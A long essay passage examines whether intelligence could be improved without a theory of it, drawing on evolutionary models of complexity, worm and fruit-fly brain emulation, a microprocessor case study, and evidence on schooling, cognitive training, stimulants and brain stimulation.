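Fisher calculated how often changes help, but not how quickly a population adapts. The evolutionary biologist H. Allen Orr used the same model in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity* (2000) and found that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits. An organism with ten times as many traits would adapt at most a tenth as fast. Complexity slows adaptation because fewer mutations help, the helpful ones are more likely to disappear by chance, and those that survive do less good.

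Orr assumed that every mutation affects every trait. Biologists call an effect on several traits pleiotropy, and for a long time they had little evidence about how common it was. *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity* (Wang, Liao and Zhang, 2010) examined large collections of mutant yeast, nematode worms and mice. In yeast, removing a typical gene affected 7 of the 279 features of cell shape measured. In mice, it affected 6 of 308 bodily traits. Most genes affected only a handful of traits, though a few affected many.

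Later studies of humans have had similar results. *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy* (Zhang, 2023) reports an analysis of 558 human traits in which the typical gene with any detectable effect influenced five traits. The two genes with the widest influence each affected 123.

These counts are probably too low. Researchers can measure only some of an organism's traits, and they miss effects smaller than their measurement errors. An effect far too small to detect in a laboratory can still matter to natural selection in a large population. Even if the counts are right, they do not remove the cost of complexity. Zhang notes that if mutations affect the same proportion of traits in simple and complex species, complex species still adapt more slowly, though the difference is smaller than Orr calculated.

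Another finding by Wang and his colleagues weakens Orr's result more directly. Orr had assumed that a mutation's total effect is the same size however many traits it affects, so a mutation that affects many traits changes each one only slightly. In yeast, they found that mutations affecting more traits also tended to change each one more. With this pattern in the model, adaptation is fastest when mutations affect an intermediate number of traits, so some complexity may even help. A study of the plant *Arabidopsis* found a similar pattern, with the clearest signs of beneficial selection in genetic variants that affected an intermediate number of traits.

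The cost of complexity therefore depends heavily on how mutations work in real organisms. Zhang calls Fisher's model a "toy model", and the numbers in the table are not estimates for any actual brain. The model does show that a system with many parts is hard to improve by random changes if every change disturbs all the parts.

### Improving one part at a time

In the 1960s, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon explained why many complex systems are instead what he called nearly decomposable, meaning that they consist of parts whose components interact strongly with one another but only weakly with the rest of the system. For example, a mechanic can fit better brakes to a car without retuning the radio, because the brakes hardly affect the radio.

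Simon illustrated the advantage with a story about two watchmakers whose customers keep interrupting them. Each watch has a thousand pieces. One man assembles each watch as a single unit, and it falls apart if he puts it down unfinished. The other builds stable units of about ten pieces and then joins them, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption with each piece, the first man has about a 0.004 per cent chance of finishing a watch without one, while the second has a 90 per cent chance of completing any given unit.

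In a nearly decomposable brain, a change to one part has to suit only the few traits in that part. By Fisher's formula, this can reduce the disadvantage of complexity only if some parts are further from their best settings than others. Suppose that the mixing desk has a hundred groups of ten sliders and that a knock moves only one group. The relevant distance is then that group's distance from its own best setting. If all the groups are equally badly set, this is a tenth of z, the distance for the whole desk. A knock of size 0.2z can never help, because even a perfectly aimed one would leave the group just as far from its best setting on the other side. A knock of size 0.02z helps 38 per cent of the time, exactly as it does when it moves the whole desk. If nearly all of the error is in one group, however, a knock to that group can be ten times larger and still help 38 per cent of the time.

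Near-decomposability is therefore most useful to someone who knows which part needs work. This may be why Welch and Waxman (2003), in *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, found that the cost of complexity largely remains when each mutation affects only a subset of the traits. Natural selection cannot direct mutations to the worst-adapted part, but an engineer can direct her changes. She only needs to know where the fault is, the same kind of partial understanding the driver has when he replaces his tyres.

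An engineer can also test the parts separately. With a thousand sliders, she could move each one slightly, listen, and put it back. After a thousand tests she would know which way to move every slider and could then move them all at once. A thousand random knocks of the best size in the table would cover only about 15 per cent of the distance. She does not need to know anything about electronics to test the sliders this way. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, works out the right direction for all of a network's parameters together. The engineer's method is reliable only if the best position for one slider does not depend much on the positions of the others, or if she takes small steps and keeps checking.

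There is some evidence that living things are organised in this way. When Wang and colleagues mapped which genes affected which traits, they found far more clustering than chance would produce. But the separation is not complete. Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008) found in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis* that many genes active in very young worm embryos have several seemingly unrelated effects. They proposed that the genes form partly overlapping groups, connected by the genes with several effects. A change to one of these connecting genes could have effects in several groups.

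This evidence is about genes and bodies, so it does not show whether the abilities that make up human intelligence can be improved separately. Memory might be fairly independent of reasoning, or every improvement in one might disturb the other. The objection from complexity is much stronger in the second case, because an engineer would have to understand the interactions or find a way to search through them.

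### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

So far we have assumed that natural selection can produce intelligence fairly reliably, given a planet and a few billion years. Shulman and Bostrom question this. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Anyone who asks how likely it was to evolve must still live on a planet where it did, just as they would if it evolved almost everywhere. Our existence alone is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

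Even if our ancestors needed extraordinary luck to become intelligent, they did so without anyone understanding how, so intelligence can arise without understanding. But if natural selection depended on such luck, people who want to produce intelligence might have to understand it after all, because they could not expect to be as lucky.

How strongly our existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose you initially think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on every suitable planet and that it evolves on one in a thousand. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all observers. On both hypotheses, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the odds remain even. According to the self-indication assumption, you should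 also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved on every suitable planet, there would be a thousand times as many observers, so the odds become a thousand to one in favour of easy evolution.

The self-indication assumption makes the evolutionary argument much stronger, but it has implications that are hard to accept. If you think there is any chance that infinitely many observers like you exist, the assumption requires you to become certain that they do. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also look for evidence that would support the easy evolution of intelligence without relying on this assumption.

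Some evidence comes from convergent evolution, where separate lines of descent independently develop the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, are also intelligent. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but its evolution in octopuses and crows is evidence that this much intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, because observers could exist without it.

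The evidence has gaps. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never lead to human intelligence, much as a chess program can beat any human player but is useless for other tasks. All of these animals also inherited neurons from the same distant ancestor, so the first neurons may have evolved only through enormous luck. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, but that may be because the first species to reach it prevents others from following.

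The timing of evolution is some evidence about the stages that convergence does not cover. Shulman and Bostrom use a model developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which a hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet's whole habitable period. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. Humans appeared after roughly 80 per cent of the Earth's habitable period had passed. If intelligence evolves on a planet within its habitable period, the chance that it does so this early is therefore about 0.8ⁿ. That is 21 per cent for seven hard steps, about 1 per cent for twenty and practically zero for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and under the model it is very unlikely that more than one came in the six million years since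 our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

This rules out the idea that every stage of human evolution depended on extraordinary luck, but a few stages may still have. If those stages were the origin of life or of complex cells, they would matter little to an engineer, who does not have to repeat them. If one was the origin of neurons, it might matter more, although she can study existing neurons.

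Chalmers accepts much of this. He is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption, and he agrees that octopus intelligence is evidence that observer selection does not undermine. He answers Plotnitsky's worry about the complexity of evolution by noting that engineers would not have to reproduce its actual history. They would need only a process that resembled evolution in the relevant ways, and it could reach intelligence by a quite different route. He admits that he cannot prove such a process would be simple enough to run within centuries, but he would be surprised if it were not, because artificial evolution achieved a good deal in its first few decades. Because of these doubts, he rests his case mainly on brain emulation.

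## Copying a nervous system: the worm and the fly

Chalmers's case relies mainly on brain emulation, which would have to work in two stages. Engineers would first copy a brain without a theory of how it thinks, then experiment on the copy to find ways to make it more intelligent.

Nobody has copied a human brain, or even a mouse's. But neuroscientists have studied the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, for decades, and in 2024 they published a wiring map of an entire adult fruit fly brain. These two animals provide the best evidence so far about the first stage.

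### What a copier has to know

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

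Alan Turing gave an early reason to doubt that anyone could copy a mind from its behaviour alone. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer, which took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and he suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time limit for such a task. Trying one number every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about one in 630,000 of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers.

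People now call this challenge Turing's wager. It is most convincing for programs whose replies look random. Human behaviour is much more regular, and language models can predict a good deal of what people write. But the wager still explains why someone who wants a faithful copy should look inside the brain.

Copying a nervous system requires knowing how each kind of part behaves as well as how the parts are connected. A map of a brain's wiring, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but it often leaves unclear whether one neuron excites or inhibits another, and how strongly. Researchers make the map from dead tissue, but they have to measure how neurons behave in a living animal.

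Anyone copying a nervous system also needs a way to tell whether the copy is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two tests. Researchers can check the model against recordings of brain activity they did not use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and compare the body's movements with the animal's. Researchers have not agreed on a standard for passing either test.

Copying a nervous system doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require deciding what to leave out. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a copy needs hormones, glial cells (the main type of brain cell besides neurons) or individual molecules. They could settle this by adding detail until the copy works, but only if they can tell when it works.

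### The worm

In 1986, John White and his colleagues published the first wiring map of *C. elegans*. They had spent fifteen years slicing worms thinly, photographing the slices and tracing neurons through the prints with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The map combined parts of five different worms. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) pointed out that it also had a large gap among the neurons of the nerve cord. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms and found that 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

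Forty years after White's map, nobody can fully predict what the worm will do. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the wiring reveals about how signals travel between neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire when hit by light and glow when active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. By their strict statistical test, a signal travelled from one neuron to the other in 6 per cent of these pairs.

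To predict responses from the wiring, the researchers built a computer model from the connectome and stimulated the same neurons in it. Pairs predicted to respond strongly did tend to respond more. But the predictions were poor overall, scoring below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing the average response every time. They then used a computer to find the strengths and signs of the known connections that best fitted the measurements, which improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

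Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate without direct connections. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells, and even an accurate wiring map does not show these signals. Randi and colleagues studied a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing connections. When they stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, although none was directly connected to it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, the same responses were weak or absent.

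The experiment has limits. The genetic changes made the worms much less active than normal ones, and the model's assumptions about timing may account for some of the mismatch. Neuropeptides may also matter less for fast signalling in large brains, since they have further to drift. But some of the mismatch doesn't depend on the model, because many pairs with a direct connection showed no detectable signal.

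Using the measured responses of one neuron to another, Randi and colleagues predicted how neurons would behave in an undisturbed worm better than they could using the wiring. They did not need to know which chemical carried each signal. This is encouraging for anyone trying to copy a nervous system, because it shows that measurements can improve predictions even when the mechanism is only partly understood.

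BAAIWorm, from 2024, is the most complete of the worm simulations described by Zanichelli and colleagues. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into many small compartments, and a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as a real one does. However, the model's makers could check only five of the neurons against electrical recordings of single cells. They grouped the rest with similar neurons and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model does not reproduce the worm's other behaviours, such as learning which smells go with food. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

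Another group ignored the biology and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. These networks can predict the worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. The results suggest that predicting roughly two minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks are a simulation rather than an emulation, and they have a mild form of Turing's problem, because many different sets of rules could have produced the same recordings.

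*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models neurons that control forward and backward crawling. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the results with the measurements by Randi and colleagues. This is a better test than watching the model crawl, since a model can crawl correctly for the wrong reasons.

### The fly

The fruit fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm's whole body. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a working model of it using little more than the newly mapped connections between about 127,000 neurons and predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. The chemical indicates whether a neuron excites or inhibits others.

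They treated every neuron as the same simple device, whose voltage v changes according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V)) / T.

Here V is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts; g is the input from other neurons, which fades within a few milliseconds; and T is 20 milliseconds, which sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to rest. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and adds to the input of every neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Shiu and colleagues took all the numbers from earlier work except the effect of a single synapse, which they had to choose themselves. With the value they chose, a resting neuron fires if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at once.

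The researchers first tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. When they stimulated the simulated sugar sensors, the neuron that controls the main muscle for this movement fired every time. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, the neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the model's success depended on the real wiring.

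They then compared the model with living flies, using light to activate each of 106 types of neuron in the feeding area. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would have no such effect, 4 also made the fly extend its proboscis.

Of the 164 predictions that could be tested, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. This figure makes the model look better than it is, because one experiment tested whether 106 types of neuron move the proboscis, and most neurons have nothing to do with it. Answering "no" for all 106 types would have been right 87 per cent of the time. Without that experiment, the model's score is 84 per cent. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did move the proboscis and wrongly picked only one that did not.

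The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding, except when the sugar signal was very strong. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to salty food, but Shiu and colleagues tested both parts of the prediction in real flies and confirmed them.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the shapes of neurons, gap junctions, neuropeptides, and internal states such as hunger. Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect because there is no activity to inhibit. This may be why the model missed the role of an inhibitory neuron called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies. The connections also never change, so the model can't learn. It represents two short circuits well, one for feeding and one for cleaning the antennae, but its makers warn that it will do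 badly wherever neuropeptides or constant inhibition matter.

In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map has about 166,700 neurons, and correcting it by hand took 44 person-years, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Within days, hobbyists had connected models based on the map to video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined how these demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find had no complete path from the senses to movement. The model that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of its visual input.

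The start-up Eon Systems has made the stronger claim that it connected an emulation of a whole fly brain to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the brain model comes from Shiu and colleagues, and that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body. Until other researchers can examine that link, they cannot tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring and how much from the engineers' choices in translating its signals into movement.

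### How far the method is from a human brain

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $10 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this level of detail is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

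Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because researchers can take as long as they need to map a dead brain but must record a living one while it works. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. The most anyone has recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, around 1 per cent of the brain, and physical limits may prevent anyone from ever recording them all.

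Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, therefore want researchers to use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then apply those rules to larger brains. If this succeeds, copying a human brain will require a detailed theory of neurons but not a theory of thought. Allen and Greaves were right that a diagram alone is not enough to duplicate a brain. Evidence from the worm suggests that the missing knowledge is largely about the parts, though larger brains may also require knowledge of how the parts work together.

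### Experimenting on a perfect copy

Suppose the first stage succeeds and researchers experiment on the copy to develop a theory, as Chalmers suggested. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something similar on a system far simpler than a brain.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s that ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed its surface under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. Engineers know exactly how a transistor behaves, so this map was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, and the simulation could start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the chip's behaviour and studied it with the standard methods of neuroscience.

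In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two numbers, that one game happened to use and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from such a result that she had found transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

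Other methods misled Jonas and Kording in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although those transistors had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, which were only by-products of the computation. Jonas and Kording had complete data and could repeat any experiment, but their analyses never came close to revealing what electrical engineering students learn about how a processor works.

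This result supports both sides of the debate. The people who copied the chip needed to know only its wiring and how a transistor behaves, yet the simulation worked perfectly. This supports the claim that a system can be copied without an explanation of the whole. But the perfect copy did not readily lead to an explanation, so it would be optimistic to assume that emulating a brain would soon lead to a theory of the mind.

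Jonas and Kording left open the possibility that other methods could explain the chip. They used common methods rather than the best possible ones, and they observed the chip only as it started three complicated games. They point out that simpler tasks, such as repeating one sum, might have revealed more. They also set out to understand the chip, not to improve it. Someone who wanted a smaller chip might use their results to remove the transistors that had made no difference when disabled one at a time, but she would not know which other games she had broken. Three games are a poor measure of everything a processor does, and an engineer who altered an emulated brain to raise a test score could likewise damage abilities the test did not measure.

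Shiu and colleagues had more success with a similar approach. In their model, they activated and silenced, one by one, the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar. They found 14 that could drive the feeding response and were also necessary for it, including several that earlier experiments had already identified. They did this without a theory of the fly's mind. They had a narrow question and a known input, and they could measure the feeding response by the firing of a single motor neuron, whereas no known neuron's firing rate measures intelligence.

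### More intelligent, or only faster?

Without understanding the brain any better, engineers could run a working emulation of a human brain on faster computers and make copies of it. At a thousand times normal speed, an emulated scientist would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. If she had spent ten years learning a subject, a thousand copies of her would know it immediately.

A simulated nervous system won't necessarily run fast. The simulation of the 6502, a chip with only a few thousand parts, ran too slowly for anyone to play the games. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main obstacles to simulating a brain the size of a mammal's are memory and moving data between processors. These are ordinary problems of computer engineering, and the objection from complexity doesn't apply to them.

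Running a mind faster or copying it does not improve its design. A mouse brain running a million times faster would not discover algebra, because it would only reach the limits of its understanding sooner. A thousand copies of one scientist would share her blind spots, at least until their experiences made them different. So making emulations faster and more numerous is not enough to satisfy Chalmers's premise of extension.

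Copying a brain could still help researchers understand it later, because a large, fast workforce of copies could do more research. How much this helps depends on the strength of the complexity brake. If each step in understanding the brain were ten times as hard as the last, researchers working a thousand times faster would complete only three more steps in the same time. If each step were twice as hard, they would complete about ten more. Neither gain would be enough on its own for an intelligence explosion, but a few steps might be enough to find the first improvement.

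Someone would have to look for that improvement by trial and error. She could strengthen one type of connection throughout the emulated brain, or add neurons to one region, then test the result and undo the change if it did harm. But each test would be slow. The benefit of a larger memory might appear only after years of simulated learning, and testing changes that affect how a brain develops would require simulating a whole childhood. If the emulation had feelings, many of these experiments would also be cruel.

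Such a search would probably find an improvement, because an emulation would not face the limits on energy and head size that constrained the human brain's evolution. But nobody has tested this, because no copy has yet been good enough to try to improve. BAAIWorm crawls less capably than a worm, and the fly model cannot learn at all.

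## Attempts to raise human intelligence

Nobody has an emulated human brain to experiment on, but people have long tried to improve living ones with schools, drugs, training programs and, more recently, electrodes. These attempts test the objection from complexity more directly than work on the worm or the fly does, because the people making them are trying to improve human minds without a theory of how the mind works.

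Researchers judge most of these methods by test scores. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ score is a proxy for intelligence, and coaching can raise it without making anyone more intelligent. So it matters both how large a gain is and whether it carries over to abilities that nobody practised.

### Schooling

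People who spend longer in education score higher on intelligence tests, but this is partly because intelligent children stay at school longer. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 28 studies of more than 600,000 people. Each study used one of three comparisons to separate the effect of schooling from the ability children started with.

| Who the researchers compared | Average age when tested | Gain per extra year |
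|---|---|---|
| People with more and less education, allowing for their scores on an earlier test | 63 | 1.2 points |
| People who did and did not have to stay at school longer after a change in the rules | 48 | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 points |

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) describes how researchers estimated the effect from the test scores of over 100,000 men entering military service at 19. Each extra year of school raised their scores by 3.7 points on average.

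All three comparisons have weaknesses. Allowing for an earlier test score removes only part of the difference in ability, because that test was imprecise. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* corrects for this and finds a smaller effect of higher education. Changes in the rules affect only the pupils who would otherwise have left early, so they reveal little about other pupils. The figure of 5.2 points comes from young children, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether these children kept their advantage as adults. Many of the children's tests also covered reading, arithmetic and other subjects that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on these tests and 3.8 on the others.

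Even so, schooling has a better record than any other method of raising intelligence test scores. The gains from staying at school longer showed no clear sign of fading by age 71.

It is less clear that schooling raises general ability, the common factor that makes people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not settle the question because most of the studies they reviewed reported results for separate tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary had earlier studied a group of Scots who took tests at 11 and again at about 70, and their results favoured the view that schooling improves specific skills rather than general ability.

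Nobody knows exactly why schooling raises intelligence test scores. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that schools may teach some of the material in the tests, train abstract thinking, or instil concentration and self-control. Teachers know that more school goes with higher scores, but not how it changes the brain. A critic could fairly reply that teachers are using the brain's ability to learn rather than improving it.

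### Training working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds while using it. People with better working memory tend to reason better, so psychologists hoped that training working memory would improve reasoning.

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and her colleagues tested whether training could improve reasoning, using a task called the dual n-back. Volunteers watched a series of positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, and had to notice when either matched the one a set number of steps earlier. After between 8 and 19 days of practice, they improved on a reasoning test they had not practised, and those who trained longer improved more.

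The comparison group in that experiment did no training, so the trained group's gain might have come from greater effort or higher expectations. Later researchers gave the comparison group a different demanding activity. When Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled the trials in 2016, they found that people who trained their working memory improved on similar memory tasks, but their reasoning improved hardly more than that of people who had done another activity.

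Working-memory training is therefore a clear example of raising a test score without raising the ability it was supposed to measure. The psychologists had good statistical evidence that people with better working memory tend to reason better, but this correlation didn't show that improving one would improve the other.

### Stimulant drugs

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared people's performance after taking one of three such drugs with performance on a placebo. The participants had slept normally, and most were in their twenties.

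Methylphenidate (Ritalin), which doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, improved it by 0.12, and d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. On a test scored like an IQ test, the first two effects would equal about 3 and 2 points. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an earlier estimate for methylphenidate of 1.4 standard deviations, or 21 points.

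Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention by just over 0.4 standard deviations, but it didn't improve every ability tested. Roberts and colleagues also note that nobody knows exactly how any of the three drugs improves thinking.

Laboratory tests of memory and attention are much simpler than most work. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a harder problem. From a set of items with different weights and values, participants had to choose the most valuable combination that a knapsack could carry. Each person did this in four sessions at least a week apart, after taking methylphenidate, modafinil, d-amphetamine or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which.

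The obvious way to fill the knapsack, taking items in order of value for weight until nothing else fits, often misses the best combination because the early choices can leave space that the remaining items don't fill well. The participants found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. However, the average value of what they packed was slightly lower on the drugs than on the placebo.

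The participants also worked harder for this slightly worse result. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones on the placebo. On methylphenidate or d-amphetamine, they moved items in and out of the knapsack six or seven more times per problem. But each move added less value, and their first full knapsack had fewer items in common with the best solution. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people more persistent but less systematic.

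People who had made above-average progress per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Participants also took standard tests of memory and reaction time, but neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how a drug would affect their packing. Someone who chose a drug by its effect on simple tests could therefore choose one that makes harder thinking worse. This was one experiment with one kind of puzzle and fairly high single doses, so it doesn't show that the drugs harm complex thinking in general.

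### Electrical stimulation

A drug spreads through the brain and acts for hours, whereas an electrode can stimulate one small region for half a second. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, and some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments.

In 2012, researchers reported that stimulating the entorhinal region improved memory for places in seven patients. This region passes information to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Jacobs, Miller and colleagues tried to build on this result with 49 patients. They delivered 50 electrical pulses a second to one of the two regions while the patients learned the location of an object in a virtual landscape or studied a list of words.

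The stimulation made memory worse in both tasks. According to Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory*, accuracy fell by an average of 9 per cent with entorhinal stimulation and 8 per cent with hippocampal stimulation. No patient improved significantly. In the 2012 experiment the objects had stayed visible during the memory test, so some patients may have found them by luck.

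Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, used a statistical program to decide when to stimulate patients' brains. The 25 patients first studied lists of 12 words without stimulation while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each patient, the researchers fitted a program, called a decoder, that used this activity to estimate how likely the patient was to remember the word on the screen. In later sessions, the system stimulated the brain for half a second whenever the estimate fell below 50 per cent.

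When the researchers stimulated the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, patients were 15 per cent more likely to recall a word than a comparable word without stimulation. That increase is relative to a normal recall rate of about 26 per cent, so even if every word had benefited, patients would have recalled about 30 per cent, which is about half a word more per list. The result was only just statistically significant.

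The decoder was far from accurate, but its builders did not need to know how a brain stores a word. Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that he forgot, it would assign the higher probability to the remembered word 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The experiments with and without a decoder also stimulated different parts of the brain, so the decoder alone may not explain why only one succeeded. When Ezzyat and colleagues used the same timing method in other regions, recall fell slightly, though not significantly, so good timing was not enough to improve it. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* reports that improvement from stimulating the lateral temporal cortex has depended on whether a decoder or chance determined the timing, so choosing the right region is not enough either.

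The exact position of the electrode also matters. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* reports that, in 47 patients, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex improved memory specifically when the electrode was near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant parts of the brain.

In a 2017 commentary in *Nature*, the bioengineers Young and Deisseroth had already suggested that white matter might explain why the 2012 and 2016 experiments disagreed. In line with Allen and Greaves's argument, they added that researchers could try stimulating many other regions, but the results might remain inconsistent until somebody understood the underlying principles. For example, reports that stimulating a structure called the fornix improved memory had led to a year-long trial in people with Alzheimer's disease. The treatment strongly changed the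 brain's metabolism but did not improve memory.

The later experiments suggest that Young and Deisseroth were partly right. Researchers got better results once they knew more about where and when to stimulate, but that knowledge was partial and mostly statistical.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg ask why humans have not already evolved a proposed improvement. The difficulty of answering this question is a general reason to expect disappointing results from simple interventions. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) argue that unless someone can answer it for a particular enhancement, we should presume that the enhancement will fail or have a hidden drawback.

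One possible answer is that the trade-offs have changed. Larger brains use more energy, and they need larger heads, which made birth more dangerous for most of human history. Surgeons can now deliver a baby by caesarean section, so a slightly larger head need not be fatal to the mother or child.

Another answer is that evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which may not be what people want. Contraception greatly reduces the number of children people have, yet many of them consider it an improvement to their lives. Similarly, if a change made people better at mathematics but less interested in having children, natural selection would tend to remove it, even if people wanted it.

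Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. It can't pass through worse designs to reach a better one. The appendix may be an example. A smaller appendix might become blocked and inflamed more easily, so natural selection could keep it from shrinking even if we would be better off without one. Evolution is also slow. Many adults still cannot digest milk, thousands of years after their ancestors began to keep cattle.

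These answers help to explain why schooling and stimulants had different results. Evolution could not have supplied algebra lessons, because people had to invent algebra first. But small genetic changes could easily have altered the level of dopamine, a chemical messenger that all three stimulants affect. If more dopamine made people better at everything, our ancestors would probably have evolved to have more of it. In the knapsack experiment, extra persistence came with less systematic thinking, which may be one drawback of more dopamine.

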